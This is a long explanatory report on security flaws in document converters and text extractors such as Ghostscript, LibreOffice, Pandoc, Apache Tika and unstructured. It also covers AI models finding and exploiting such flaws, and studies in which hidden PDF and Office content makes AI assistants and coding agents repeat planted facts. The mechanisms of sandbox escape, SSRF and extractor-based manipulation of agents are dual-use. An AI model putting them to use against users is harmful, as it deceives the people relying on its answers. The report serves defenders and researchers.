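The old SAFER kept its lists as PostScript objects, in the same storage that PostScript programs use for their own data. It checked only PostScript's own file-handling commands. Ghostscript also opens files for other reasons, such as when a document names a colour profile, and the developers had dealt with those cases by restricting parts of the language or adding checks as the need arose. Liddell concedes that this early decision made the PostScript environment almost impossible to secure completely. A document could even remove SAFER by using PostScript's standard save and restore feature to return the interpreter to a state from before SAFER took effect.

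Version 9.50, released in October 2019, moved the lists and the checks into Ghostscript's core, which is written in C. Once the checks are active, PostScript code cannot turn them off, and the interpreter stops if a document tries to extend the lists. The release also made SAFER the default, whereas previously the developers of each application had to remember to enable it.

Liddell wrote that PostScript could neither reach nor influence the memory holding the new lists. That is true only if the interpreter has no bug that lets a document write to memory it shouldn't, because the lists are still in the same process. Liddell also wrote that nobody had ever proved an exploit capable of hijacking a user's system, which is hard to reconcile with the attacks of April 2017 or with CERT/CC's warning that an outsider could run any command.

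The next failures, CVE-2021-3781 and CVE-2023-36664, were simpler and did not depend on corrupting memory. Both involved pipes, which send Ghostscript's output to another program instead of a file. Pipes are useful for printing, but a document that can open one can start a command. The new checks mishandled pipe names, so a document could do this even with SAFER on. Artifex corrected the checks in versions 9.55.0 and 10.01.2. A check on names has to recognise every form a name can take, which ImageMagick's "secure" policy also failed to do.

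### CVE-2024-29510 and its medium score

Codean Labs, a security company, found six more flaws in Ghostscript, which Artifex fixed in versions 10.03.0 and 10.03.1. The most serious, CVE-2024-29510, was in a printer driver that used text from the document as a template for formatting its output. An attacker could write a template to read and corrupt Ghostscript's memory, then use that access to bypass SAFER and run commands.

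SecurityWeek's *Attackers Exploiting Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Ghostscript* reports that the fix came out in early May 2024. Codean Labs waited until early July to publish the details and a demonstration, which gave administrators about two months to update. SecurityWeek reported attacks about a week after the details came out, based on a statement by Bill Mill, a developer at the software company ReadMe. CISA's assessment from the same week records a public demonstration but no attacks, so the scale of the exploitation is unclear.

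Many of them may have seen no reason to hurry. GCVE's *CVE-2024-29510* (2024) lists CISA's score of 6.3, or "medium". The score is for a local attack that requires a user to take some action, such as opening the file, and that reveals data but does not let the attacker change anything or interrupt the service.

Codean Labs warned of a significant impact on web applications that convert or preview documents, because these often use Ghostscript without the user seeing it. Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise made a similar point about automatic document processing in thousands of organisations. On a server that processes documents this way, a remote upload starts the conversion without anyone opening the file.

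The score is partly defensible because Ghostscript is a command-line program that reads files on the machine where it runs. The web form that accepts a stranger's file belongs to another product, which can have its own CVE number and score. But this justifies only the score's assumptions about how a file reaches Ghostscript. It does not explain why the flaw was rated as causing no loss of integrity when Codean Labs had used it to run commands.

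These assumptions greatly affect the score. Changing only the two delivery entries, so that the attack comes over a network and needs no user action, raises the CVSS 3.1 score from 6.3 to 8.6. Counting a full loss of integrity and availability as well brings it to 10. CERT/CC had scored the 2018 flaws as reachable over a network without a login, which gave 7.5 under an older version of CVSS. An organisation that installs "high" and "critical" fixes first would have fixed the 2018 flaws promptly and left the 2024 flaw for later, although an attacker could exploit either through the same upload form.

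In June 2026 the GCVE entry also included a separate estimate of the chance of exploitation activity within 30 days. It was about 8 percent, higher than for 92 percent of all catalogued flaws. For a converter that processes files unattended, that estimate was a better guide to urgency than the "medium" rating.

### Removing features

Artifex has since been removing features from Ghostscript. According to the release notes, Ghostscript's *News* (2026), version 10.03.1 dropped several nonstandard PostScript commands, including one that was "essentially impossible to secure". Since version 10.04.0, a document can by default use only the output driver chosen by the person or program that starts Ghostscript. This prevents a hostile document from selecting an obscure printer driver like the one in CVE-2024-29510.

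This partly reverses the thinking behind 9.50. In 2019 Liddell said an advantage of the new file checks was that Ghostscript no longer needed to restrict how documents configure their output. Those restrictions had broken some real print jobs. But the file checks don't prevent memory corruption in a driver, and letting documents choose any driver gave attackers more code to search for such bugs.

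Ghostscript 10.07.1, released in May 2026, removed a command for creating temporary files and stopped giving documents access to the temporary folder by default. Ormandy had reported in 2018 that the restrictions on that command seemed to be broken. Older releases still give documents access to the folder by default, and the PostScript attack in CERT/CC's ImageTragick2 note used that access.

### Upload2Shell

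In version 10.08.0, released on 8 September 2026, Artifex fixed another way past SAFER, CVE-2026-125396, which its finders at pwn.ai named Upload2Shell. The code that loads fonts kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, a flaw known as a use-after-free. The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026) quotes Ken Sharp, the developer who handled the fix, as calling the code involved "well known to be a vulnerability, but difficult to eradicate". Artifex is moving the vulnerable step into safer code.

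The public description followed on 17 November. Yibelo (2026), in *How We Hacked the Pipes*, reports that almost every application pwn.ai tested with file uploads could end up passing a file to Ghostscript. The company demonstrated the full attack on about ten, and each time the command ran under the low-privilege account that did the rendering. They included:

- a shared print queue on Debian 13, which accepted anonymous jobs
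- Roundcube, a webmail program, which processed an attachment as soon as the recipient opened the message
- public upload forms in two WordPress plugins, Forminator and Essential Addons for Elementor
- WordPress itself, where the attacker needed an account with permission to upload files.

In most of these cases, the application's developers never chose to run PostScript. Their code called an image library, which called Ghostscript. ImageMagick, the widely used Python library Pillow, and some builds of libvips, a fast library for making thumbnails, can all do this. Pillow is an obvious choice for a coding agent writing a short script to crop an image. Yibelo also found image-decoding calls in the source code of three popular AI image generators, InvokeAI, AUTOMATIC1111 and ComfyUI, though this is weaker evidence than a demonstrated attack. Several other decoders, including OpenCV and the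 standard ones for Java and Go, did not start Ghostscript in the tests. A developer whose application doesn't need PostScript can therefore avoid this risk by choosing a different library.

The CVE entry for Upload2Shell gives the flaw a score of 8.5 and, like the 2024 entry, classifies it as local, although pwn.ai reached Ghostscript through print jobs, email and web forms. The WordPress part of the route has a separate CVE entry. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65640* (2026) lists that part as a network attack that requires an account but no action by another user, with a score of 8.8.

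Nobody had reported an attack using Upload2Shell by 22 November, five days after the details appeared. That is mildly reassuring at best, because in 2024 the first report of attacks took about a week.

Updates have also been uneven. WordPress closed its part of the route on 12 August in version 7.0.4 and supplied the fix for every older branch back to 4.7, but that doesn't protect other programs on the same server that use Ghostscript. In mid-November, Debian 12 was still on pwn.ai's list of vulnerable systems, and Amazon Linux had a fix pending. Updating the operating system may also leave a second copy of Ghostscript unpatched inside a container or an application. The CVE entry appeared only in November, so for about two months a tool that looks for known CVE numbers could not have detected the flaw.

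### What AI systems have found

iTnews' *AI-found Ghostscript flaw turned file uploads into remote code execution* credits AI with the discovery of Upload2Shell, and pwn.ai's tool had already found gaps in ImageMagick's policies earlier in the year. According to Yibelo, the same work on Ghostscript turned up several other flaws, some of which Artifex was still fixing in November.

Anthropic had reported a Ghostscript flaw in February, one of more than 500 serious flaws its model Claude Opus 4.6 found in open-source software (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic's researchers gave the model ordinary debugging and testing tools in an isolated environment, without instructions on how to use them, and checked that each reported flaw was real. The Ghostscript flaw was a missing bounds check, meaning the program did not test whether data fit in the memory set aside for it. A hostile file could therefore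 crash the program. Artifex has since fixed the flaw.

According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Claude found the Ghostscript flaw by searching the project's history of changes. It had already tried fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or damaged data, and reading the code, and had found nothing. After finding the flaw, it looked for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. A project's history helps with this because programmers often repeat a mistake and later fix only the instance that somebody reported. Ghostscript's history is public, so an attacker with a comparable model can search it too.

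On the evidence so far, finding flaws with AI has helped Ghostscript's defenders. Artifex fixed both Upload2Shell and the flaw Claude found, and nobody has reported attacks using either. But these are only two cases, and attackers don't announce the flaws they plan to use. The benefit also depends on how quickly a fix reaches the copy of Ghostscript that handles the files.

That delay has become more dangerous, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked them to attack the unfixed version. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Fixes took a median of 19 days to get from Firefox's public source code to users. The study did not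 cover Ghostscript, but Ghostscript's source code is also public, and some Linux distributions still lacked the Upload2Shell fix after more than two months.

Anthropic expects defenders to benefit most in the long run, because developers will be able to find flaws before they release new code. It accepts that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly. The blog post *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my* is more pessimistic about the short term, arguing that it is probably impossible to keep these abilities from attackers because anyone one company turns away can go to another.

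### Can a program confine code that may corrupt its memory?

SAFER's design is weak because it keeps its lists in Ghostscript's memory, where the hostile document's program also runs. Only the correctness of the interpreter stops that program from changing the lists. Any memory error that a document can trigger and control may therefore disable SAFER, and such errors are a constant risk in Ghostscript because it is written mainly in C.

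The record supports this, but memory errors account for only some of the failures.

| Year | What went wrong | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ghostscript mistook one type of data for another | Memory error |
| 2018 | Access checks lapsed, type checks were missing, and memory became corrupted | Both |
| 2021 | The checks mishandled pipes | Faulty check |
| 2023 | The checks mishandled pipes again | Faulty check |
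| 2024 | A printer driver used the document's text as a template | Memory error |
| 2026 | The font loader used memory it had already released | Memory error |

The flaws of 2021 and 2023 could have occurred even if Artifex had rewritten all of Ghostscript in a memory-safe language. The operating system enforces its limits from outside the process, so they could have contained both these flaws and memory errors, depending on how strictly the administrator had set them.

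It is hard to tell in advance which memory errors an attacker can control, even if most only crash a program. Anthropic reported nothing worse than a crash from the missing bounds check, for example. PostScript makes these errors easier to control than most formats do, because a hostile PostScript file is a program that can calculate and react as it runs, rather than fixed data like a photo.

Mozilla's JavaScript engine, which routinely runs strangers' scripts, could not reliably confine hostile code by itself either, though Mozilla has far more people working on security than Artifex does. Xiao and colleagues tested the engine alone and counted an exploit as successful only if it read a file that the engine is supposed to keep out of reach. Mythos Preview managed that with eight of the 18 flaws. In the full browser, a sandbox enforced by the operating system surrounds the process that runs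 the engine.

The argument would not hold for a program that could not corrupt its own memory. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical components to languages such as Rust, which prevent most of these errors, and Artifex is doing something similar with one step of font loading. The rest of Ghostscript is C code written over decades, so the argument holds for now. SAFER is still worth leaving on, because without it a hostile document can read the account's files with ordinary PostScript commands, without exploiting a flaw. For untrusted files, though, Ormandy's 2018 advice is still the safer default, and a service that doesn't need PostScript loses little by following it.

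## What have office-document converters and text extractors allowed a document to do?

Since 2024, researchers have shown that an office document could write files on the machine that converted it, send out the machine's secrets, read its private files or make it contact other servers. Office documents are mostly data, unlike PostScript files, which are dangerous to render because each one is a program. In these attacks, the converter or extractor used an ordinary function, such as saving an attachment or fetching a link, on a name or address that the document's author had supplied, so no memory corruption was needed.

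### What a document can carry

A modern office document is a package of parts, and several of those parts lead a converter to do more than read text.

| Part | Ordinary purpose | What a converter may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Link to an outside image or page | Keeps a picture or table up to date | Fetch the address from inside the converter's own network |
| Embedded or attached file | Keeps supporting material together | Save it to disk under a name the author chose |
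| Embedded font | Makes the text look the same on every machine | Save the font to disk and load it |
| Macro | Automates repetitive work | Run the author's program, if the settings allow it |
| XML | Stores text, layout and form entries | Look up definitions in other files or on other servers |

On a desktop, an office program can prompt the user before it runs a macro or updates a link. A server or an agent usually runs the same program "headless", meaning without a window. It passes the program a file and collects the result, so nobody sees a warning or notices odd behaviour. Ubuntu's *USN-7228-1* (2025), a security notice about LibreOffice, warns of what an attacker could do by tricking a "user or automated system" into opening a hostile file. An automated system is easy to trick if its job is to open every file it receives.

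### LibreOffice: a font's name and an image's address

LibreOffice is a free office suite that can also convert documents from the command line. In November 2024, Codean Labs, the company that found that year's Ghostscript flaws, reported two flaws in LibreOffice. Both took effect as soon as LibreOffice loaded a document, on a desktop or a server.

CVE-2024-12425 was a path traversal flaw in how LibreOffice handled embedded fonts. When a document contained a font, LibreOffice saved it in a temporary folder under a file name based on the font's name, without checking that the path stayed inside the folder. According to LibreOffice's *CVE-2024-12425* (2025), an attacker could therefore place the file anywhere the user had permission to write. Codean Labs' *Exploiting LibreOffice (CVE-2024-12425 and CVE-2024-12426)* adds that the file didn't have to contain a font, because LibreOffice saved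 the data before examining it. The file also wasn't deleted afterwards, because the clean-up routine covered only the temporary folder.

The attacker could not change the file's extension, which was always ".ttf". This made the flaw much less useful, because most programs ignore a stray font file. Codean Labs gives two exceptions: a file in a website's public folder might reach visitors' browsers, and some programs read every file in a certain folder, whatever its name.

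The other flaw, CVE-2024-12426, leaked information through links. LibreOffice fetches outside images that a document refers to, and it has an internal feature that inserts settings into an address before fetching it. Because this feature also worked on addresses inside documents, an attacker could write a link that made LibreOffice add a secret from the machine to the address and send it to the attacker's server.

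The feature could read environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to each program. Developers often store passwords and access keys there, including the keys agents use for online services. The feature could also read values from configuration files, and it accepted such loose formatting that it worked on many other files. Codean Labs demonstrated this by extracting a password-reset code from a stored email.

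LibreOffice's developers fixed both flaws in version 24.8.4, released on 19 December 2024, and published the details 19 days later. According to LibreOffice's *CVE-2024-12426* (2025), the program no longer expands settings in addresses that come from documents. The internal feature still exists, but LibreOffice now distinguishes addresses in its own configuration from those in documents. The Tymshare compiler did not make this distinction for file names. The fix does not affect ordinary linked images, which Codean Labs considers a minor SSRF risk on servers.

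There is no public sign that attackers used either flaw. CISA's assessment, which GCVE reproduces, records no exploitation of the file-writing flaw, and Codean Labs reports none for either.

On 5 October 2026 the Document Foundation, which publishes LibreOffice, announced six more flaws in the program, according to the Japanese software site 窓の杜's *「LibreOffice」で6件の脆弱性修正、「Apache OpenOffice」共通の問題にも先んじて対処* (2026). Opening a hostile document could make LibreOffice read or write files, send information out or run code. The most serious flaw, described in The Hacker News' *LibreOffice and OpenOffice Flaws Let Malicious Spreadsheets Run Code Without Macro Warnings* (2026), affected installations with Java enabled. The 26.2 series has the fixes from version 26.2.5, and the 26.8 series has had them since its first release. LibreOffice fixed the problem it shared with Apache OpenOffice, a related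 office suite, before OpenOffice did.

Six weeks later the Document Foundation disclosed another way to cause the same problem. LibreOffice can fill a spreadsheet table from a database, using a connecting program written in Java. Intruder's *CVE-2026-104007* (2026) explains that LibreOffice took the location of that program from the database document, so the document could supply its own code. LibreOffice now uses only the location in the user's settings. It also waits for the user to allow links before connecting to a database at a web address. A headless server has no user to ask, so the second protection works there only if LibreOffice treats no answer as a refusal. An administrator whose converter never needs a database can avoid the problem by leaving Java disabled.

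LibreOffice also has memory errors. Its *Security Advisories* credits Anthropic's agents with finding several in September 2026, in the code that imports PDFs, fonts and an older picture format. A memory-safe language would have prevented those errors but not the font-name, link or Java flaws, in which the code ran as written.

### The cloud metadata service

The attacks on Pandoc targeted the metadata service that cloud providers run for rented servers. Programs on these servers often need credentials to reach the owner's storage or databases. To avoid keeping passwords on the server, the metadata service supplies temporary credentials for whatever role the owner has assigned to the machine. Programs on the machine can reach the service at a fixed internal address. Amazon and Microsoft call it the Instance Metadata Service, or IMDS.

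In Amazon's original version, IMDSv1, any program on the server can get the credentials with a single plain web request. This is ambient authority, since the request succeeds because of where it comes from. An outsider can't reach the address directly, but a converter running on the server can. An outsider who can make the converter fetch that address and return the result gets the credentials. Attackers have done this with other software. According to Google Cloud, a group known as UNC2903 used SSRF in Adminer, a database management tool, to make a victim's server display its credentials in an error message.

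IMDSv2, the newer version of Amazon's instance metadata service, requires a program to obtain a session token with a PUT request and include it in a header of each later request. Legitimate software can do this easily, but a linked image or page only makes a converter send a plain GET request, which the service rejects because it has no token.

This protection doesn't cover other internal servers, many of which answer plain requests. It also doesn't stop an attacker who can run code on the machine, because that code can complete both steps. If an attacker gets credentials, the damage depends on the role's permissions, and a machine that only converts documents may not need a role.

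### What happened in the Pandoc attacks

When Pandoc reads a web page containing an iframe, which displays another page inside the first, it fetches the other page and includes its contents in the output. Someone who can submit a page to a server running Pandoc can use an iframe to make the server fetch addresses that only it can reach (CVE-2025-51591).

The cloud security company Wiz found attackers trying this. According to Wiz's *IMDS Abused*, its researchers looked for common programs that almost never contact the metadata service, because an exception might indicate a break-in. Pandoc was present in many of the cloud environments that Wiz monitors but requested sensitive metadata in fewer than 2 percent of them. Investigating these exceptions led the researchers to a popular web service, which Wiz does not name, that converted users' HTML documents without turning on either of the protections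 in Pandoc's manual. An attacker had submitted documents whose iframes pointed to the metadata service.

The metadata service rejected every attempt to get credentials because the server required IMDSv2. Wiz believes the attacker would probably have succeeded under IMDSv1. CRN's *Hackers Target AWS IMDS And EC2 To Steal Credentials* also reports that IMDSv2 stopped the attack.

Pandoc sent the requests, so the SSRF worked, and only the metadata service's own check protected the credentials. Wiz says the attacker could still reach other internal servers, but does not report what, if anything, the attacker read there.

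Wiz could detect the attacks because it monitors which programs contact the metadata service, something few operators of document converters would think to do.

The same search turned up SSRF in a misconfigured copy of ClickHouse, a database program, on Google's cloud. The attacker reached the metadata service, but the machine's credentials had too few privileges for the attacker to do much harm. Wiz attributes this more to luck than to design, although deliberately limiting the machine's privileges would have had the same effect.

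### Is fetching a linked page a flaw?

Pandoc's developers have never accepted that its iframe behaviour is a security issue. RealestName reported it to them in March 2025 after testing a website's "Export to PDF" function (*SSRF When Generating PDFs from User-Controlled HTML*, 2025). One developer replied that it was not a security issue in Pandoc but might deserve a place in the manual. The project's owner did not at first see any risk, reasoning that a browser would display the same iframe and that anyone who converts a page with private information should expect to find that information in the PDF.

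The first developer then pointed out that if a company offers conversion as a service, its server may be able to open pages on the internal network that the person submitting the file can't. The owner accepted that this differed from ordinary file inclusion, added a separate warning to the manual and closed the issue the same day.

The behaviour still got a CVE number that July. NVD's *CVE-2025-51591 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that an attacker can "compromise the whole infrastructure". In a later discussion, *Patch for CVE-2025-51591*, one of Pandoc's developers complained that the entry was vague and linked to unrelated or nonexistent websites. The developer wrote "we don't consider this a bug in the code", but accepted that people could use Pandoc in ways that create a security problem.

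The participants also considered whether the cause was wkhtmltopdf, a separate program that Pandoc can call to make PDFs and that has its own SSRF flaw. According to the current Pandoc manual, both programs are responsible, because Pandoc's own HTML reader fetches the contents of iframes and wkhtmltopdf adds a risk that Pandoc's sandbox cannot remove. The developers of wkhtmltopdf have abandoned it and advise against using it on untrusted files.

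Someone then proposed turning the sandbox on by default. According to a summary of *Make --sandbox default behavior*, the maintainers declined because Pandoc is a command-line tool and its manual already recommends the sandbox for untrusted input. Another reason was that the sandbox stops Pandoc from placing images in Word, OpenDocument and EPUB files, so the change would have broken a routine task for people converting their own documents.

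The CVE entry has been hard for others to act on, because no version of Pandoc removes the behaviour:

- Red Hat's *CVE-2025-51591* gives the flaw a score of 4.8 and tells users to turn on the sandbox. The score in the CVE entry itself is 3.7, which is hard to square with the compromise of a whole infrastructure.
- Debian's *CVE-2025-51591* lists every supported version as vulnerable, rates the problem "unimportant" and notes that the fix only changes the documentation.
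- Moroney (2025), in *CVE-2025-51591 pandoc*, raised the problem with the maintainers of a Fedora package collection. The packager, Jens Petersen, replied that the only possible change was to add the warning to the manual page, and the ticket ended a year later with the status "CANTFIX".

The developers' position is mostly right. Fetching an iframe is useful to someone converting their own page, and Wiz traced the attacks to a web service's "insecure use" of Pandoc. But a warning in the manual is weak protection, as the developers' first reaction shows. The person who knows Pandoc best needed someone to explain how running it on a server changes the risk, and a programmer adding an export button is less likely to work that out alone. Microsoft divides responsibility the same way for MarkItDown.

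Pandoc's manual describes several safeguards. Developers can run Pandoc as a small local server that is always sandboxed, or as a WebAssembly program, a form of code that runs in an isolated environment. They can also set Pandoc to leave iframes in HTML input unprocessed.

### Apache Tika: the update that missed the flaw

Apache Tika extracts text and metadata from more than a thousand file types through a single interface. Search engines and document systems use it to index files, and Tika now provides instructions that an AI agent can use to convert files to Markdown.

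CVE-2025-66516 was an XML external entity flaw in Apache Tika. A PDF can contain a form in XFA, an XML-based format. When Tika processed such a form, it looked up external entities that the PDF's author had defined. Akamai's *CVE-2025-66516* explains that a hostile PDF could make a server read internal files or send requests to other machines. Tika did this with the permissions of the account running it.

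Two Amazon researchers, Paras Jain and Yakov Shafranovich, had already reported the flaw, and it was published as CVE-2025-54988 in August 2025. That entry listed Tika's PDF module as the affected package. But developers can update Tika's packages separately, and the PDF module relied on a central package, tika-core, to process XML.

Tim Allison, who leads the Tika project, corrected the August notice on 4 December in *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025). He explained that the flaw and its fix were in tika-core, and that the PDF module was only the entry point. A developer who had followed the August notice and updated only the PDF module could still have a vulnerable application. The notice also omitted Tika's older 1.x series, where the PDF parser was in a package with a different name.

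Tika 3.2.2, released on 7 August, contained the fix, so anyone who then updated every Tika package was safe. People who updated only the PDF module may have believed for almost four months that they had fixed the problem. Many automated scanners compare an application's packages with the ones named in CVE entries, and in August an application with a new PDF module and an old core would have passed that comparison.

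Estimates of the severity also changed. Arghire's *Critical Apache Tika Vulnerability Leads to XXE Injection* reported a score of 10 out of 10 in December, but the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), now lists 8.4. It classifies the attack as local, as does the record for the 2024 Ghostscript flaw. The Ghostscript record lists user action as required, but the Tika record does not, which fits a server that indexes every file it receives.

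No reported attacks have used the flaw. Censys' *December 8 Advisory* (2025) reported 565 potentially vulnerable Tika servers on the internet and no known exploitation. The count leaves out applications that contain Tika as a library, which Censys can't detect from outside. CISA recorded a public demonstration in January 2026, and OffSeq's *Critical XXE Bug CVE-2025-66516 (CVSS 10.0) Hits Apache Tika, Requires Urgent Patch* still reported no attacks at the end of October.

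Apache Tika's *Security*, the project's list of past problems, lists earlier flaws of the same class, including external entity flaws in several parsers in 2016. A library that handles a thousand formats has many places where a document can supply XML or a file name, and fixing one does not fix the others.

In July 2026, *CVE-2026-66755* (Allison, 2026) described another of those places, a path traversal flaw in Tika's parser for ISA-Tab. In this scientific data format, one file names the others in a dataset. A file name could point outside the dataset's folder, and Tika would then add the contents of a private file to the extracted text. The attacker first had to place files in a folder that Tika would process. The flaw had been present since version 1.8, and Allison recommended updating to 3.3.2.

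In an AI system, that extracted text goes to the model or into a search index, so the private file's contents could appear in an answer to anyone who can question the assistant, including the attacker. The attacker would not need a network connection from the Tika server to retrieve them.

Apache Tika's *Security Model* tells users to "assume a hostile file may crash, hang, or take over the parsing process". It recommends a sandbox, network isolation and few privileges. Version 4.0.0, released in August 2026, moved most parsing into separate processes so that a bad file can't crash the main program. The built-in limits on those processes cover only memory and time. Whoever runs Tika still has to restrict which files the processes can read and which servers they can contact, and those are the restrictions that matter for an external entity flaw.

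### unstructured: attachments in an AI pipeline

The Python library unstructured is made to prepare files for AI systems. It extracts the text from a file and splits it into short passages. A pipeline then stores the passages in a database, where an assistant can find the ones relevant to a question. The library accepts many file types, including .msg, Microsoft Outlook's format for saved emails.

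In *DESTRUCTURED*, Attias (2026) described a path traversal flaw in how the unstructured library handled email attachments. To extract text from an attachment, the library first saved a copy in a temporary folder under the attachment's original name, which the sender chooses. It did not check that the path stayed inside the folder, so a sender could create or overwrite any file that the account running the library could write to.

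This was the same mistake as in LibreOffice's font code, but with far worse consequences, because the attacker controlled the full file name as well as the contents. Attias, a researcher at the security company Cyera, notes that such control almost always lets an attacker run code. OSV's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. The attack is also suited to ingestion pipelines, since anyone can email a company and the pipeline may process saved messages without a person opening them.

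Unstructured.io, the company behind the library, fixed the flaw in version 0.18.18, released nine days after Attias reported it. The company then delayed the CVE entry for almost three months so that large customers could update the copies they ran themselves. Attias objected that other users remained at risk. The company published the entry in February 2026, after Attias set a date for disclosing the flaw publicly.

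Delaying publication helped customers who knew an urgent update was coming. But an attacker could already have found the fix in the library's public source code. Users of the free library had less reason to update quickly, because they had no notice that this update fixed a critical flaw. Neither Attias nor OSV reports any attacks.

It is hard to say how many systems were vulnerable. Attias cites more than 4 million downloads a month and says that 87 percent of Fortune 1000 companies use the library, but neither figure measures how many users processed Outlook emails from strangers. Many developers use the library without choosing it directly. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building AI applications, can call unstructured for a developer, and Open WebUI, a chat interface, uses it to process documents. In each, a developer may see only a function that loads a file.

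A second flaw, CVE-2026-71428, became public in August 2026 with a severity score of 9.3. Some of the library's functions accept a web address in place of a file and download the page. According to vuln.today's *Unstructured*, these functions did not block requests to internal servers or the cloud metadata service, and they returned the response as extracted text. The flaw affected releases from version 0.4.7 until version 0.24.0, which sends downloads through shared code that can check them. It is unclear whether an exploit is public, because vuln.today tags the entry as having a demonstration but states in its summary that none was known.

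The program that calls the library supplies the address, so a document cannot trigger this SSRF by itself. That program might be a website that lets users submit links, or an agent that decides to open a link it read in a supplier's invoice.

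## How can a converter show the agent something the user never saw?

A supplier's invoice can mislead an agent even if the converter has no flaw. A bookkeeper opens the file in an office program, which displays the page, while the agent receives text that an extractor collected from the file's internal parts. Because the two programs follow different parts of the format, one valid file can show the bookkeeper one amount and give the agent another. Three studies from 2026 found such differences in every extractor they tested. Nearly every AI service they tested also repeated false information that a person viewing the page would not see.

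### Drawing a page and extracting its text

According to *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, the PDF standard does not require the drawn page and the extracted text to match. A PDF viewer draws a letter by looking up its shape in a font. A text extractor looks up which character the letter's code stands for, usually in a separate table that lets people search and copy text in unusual fonts. If the table is missing, the extractor has to infer the character from other clues, and different extractors do this differently. A PDF can also hold replacement text for accessibility software. The format is much older than language models, and a person who copies a paragraph can usually see whether it came out right.

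Office documents require an extractor to make more decisions, which Li divides into three: which parts of the file to read, whether to apply its display rules, and what order to put the text in. A Word footer is in a separate part of the file from the main text. A spreadsheet may store 1,000,000 but display $1,000 because its author chose to show thousands. The text boxes on a slide have positions but no official reading order, so each extractor must choose one.

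These features are common in ordinary files, so a misleading file doesn't have to look unusual to a person or a virus scanner. In Li's sample of government and open-data documents, 7 percent of spreadsheets displayed a value that differed materially from the stored one, and 56 percent of Word documents had a footer. Speaker notes, which many extractors read but a slide show hides, appeared in 71 percent of presentations.

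### Three tests of extractors

*What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, published in June, used a machine-readable version of the PDF standard to look for places where the displayed page and the extracted text could differ. It generated 532 groups of test files and narrowed the results to 25 distinct gaps. Some gaps hide text from the reader. In others, everything stays visible, but the extractor returns different characters or puts them in a different order.

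The researchers then ran a one-page test file for each gap through 16 PDF processing stacks. Ten of these can both draw pages and extract text, so the researchers could compare the text each one extracted with the page it drew. Adobe Acrobat did best of the ten, but its text differed from its drawn page on 9 of the 25 gaps. PDFium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser, differed on 22.

In August 2026, *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) applied a similar method to Office Open XML, the format of modern Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. A language model read the specification and proposed 639 candidates. The researchers kept 21 distinct cases in which Microsoft Office showed a harmless value while at least one extractor returned a planted one. They excluded speaker notes and text that is only camouflaged, such as white text on a white page.

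All 13 extraction tools tested returned planted content in at least one case. MarkItDown did so in 17 of the 21 cases and Apache Tika in 16. The library python-docx, which reads only Word files, returned it in just one of the eight Word cases, mainly because it reads less of the file. But it also dropped six kinds of content that a reader can see in Li's tests, including headers, footers and footnotes. Switching to a more thorough extractor may recover the footnotes but also let in the hidden text.

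Li's November study placed marked text throughout Office files and checked which marks ten extractors returned. It found 31 places where at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. In 19, an extractor returned invisible content, and in the other 12, an extractor dropped visible content. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors returned a test slide's text in an order no reader would follow. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned a stored value where Excel displays a different one. Tika was the exception, but in the August study it returned the stored value when other display rules applied.

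Liu and colleagues also traced which extractors 16 popular open-source AI projects use by default. The projects rely on a small number of shared libraries, and four of the projects, including Microsoft's AutoGen, use MarkItDown. The researchers read the source code but did not run the projects, so they did not test whether an attack would succeed. Switching libraries could considerably change a project's exposure through Word files, but it would probably make little difference for spreadsheets, since all the libraries these projects use return most of the planted values.

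### What the models answered

An extractor's mistake matters only if it changes what the model tells the user, so each study also tested complete AI services.

| Study | Extractors | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (June) | 16 PDF stacks, which differed from the page on 9 to 22 of 25 gaps | 7 services, each misled by 12 to 21 of the 25 gaps |
| Liu and colleagues (August) | 13 tools, all of which returned planted content | 4 programming interfaces, misled in 48 to 76 percent of trials, and 7 web chatbots, misled in 52 to 76 percent |
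| Li (November) | 10 extractors, all of which differed from the page | 4 chat assistants and 4 coding agents, misled in 64 percent of trials overall |

The results in the last column are not directly comparable, because the June study counted a gap if it misled a service at least once in ten attempts, while the other two counted individual trials. The June study's low threshold made little difference, since about 95 percent of the combinations that ever worked did so at least eight times out of ten. With the gaps removed from the test files, none of 1,260 runs produced the false answer.

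For the August study, Liu and colleagues built 210 documents from real financial reports, each with one planted fact. They ran 8,400 trials through programming interfaces and 1,470 through web chatbots. Clean copies of the documents never produced the planted fact. For 98 percent of document and service pairs, all ten attempts had the same outcome. If the models had been misreading the text, the results would probably have varied more.

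Li tested five attacks, ten times each, on the versions of eight products that the public used in October 2026. The attacks added a hidden claim, dropped a visible warning, changed a displayed value, reversed the parties in a contract clause, or changed a word by joining a hidden fragment to it. Changing the displayed value worked best, misleading seven of the eight products in at least nine of ten trials. These results cover a small number of files and don't show how often a typical document would mislead a product.

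Li also ran a controlled test to separate the extractor's effect from the model's. Three current models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, received only extracted text and a neutral question. All three gave the false answer every time they received MarkItDown's output from the misleading files, and the right answer every time the text came from clean files. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items but found no discrepancy because the extractor had inflated those too. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied text, so they had no other way to check.

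### Does the choice of model matter?

Li concludes that susceptibility depends on the ingestion path. The clearest evidence comes from comparing products from the same company. The table gives the share of trials in which Li's attacks misled each product.

| Company | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, 80% | Claude Code, 24% |
| Google | Gemini, 100% | Antigravity, 22% |
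| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 80% | GitHub Copilot CLI, 86% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, 40% | Codex, 82% |

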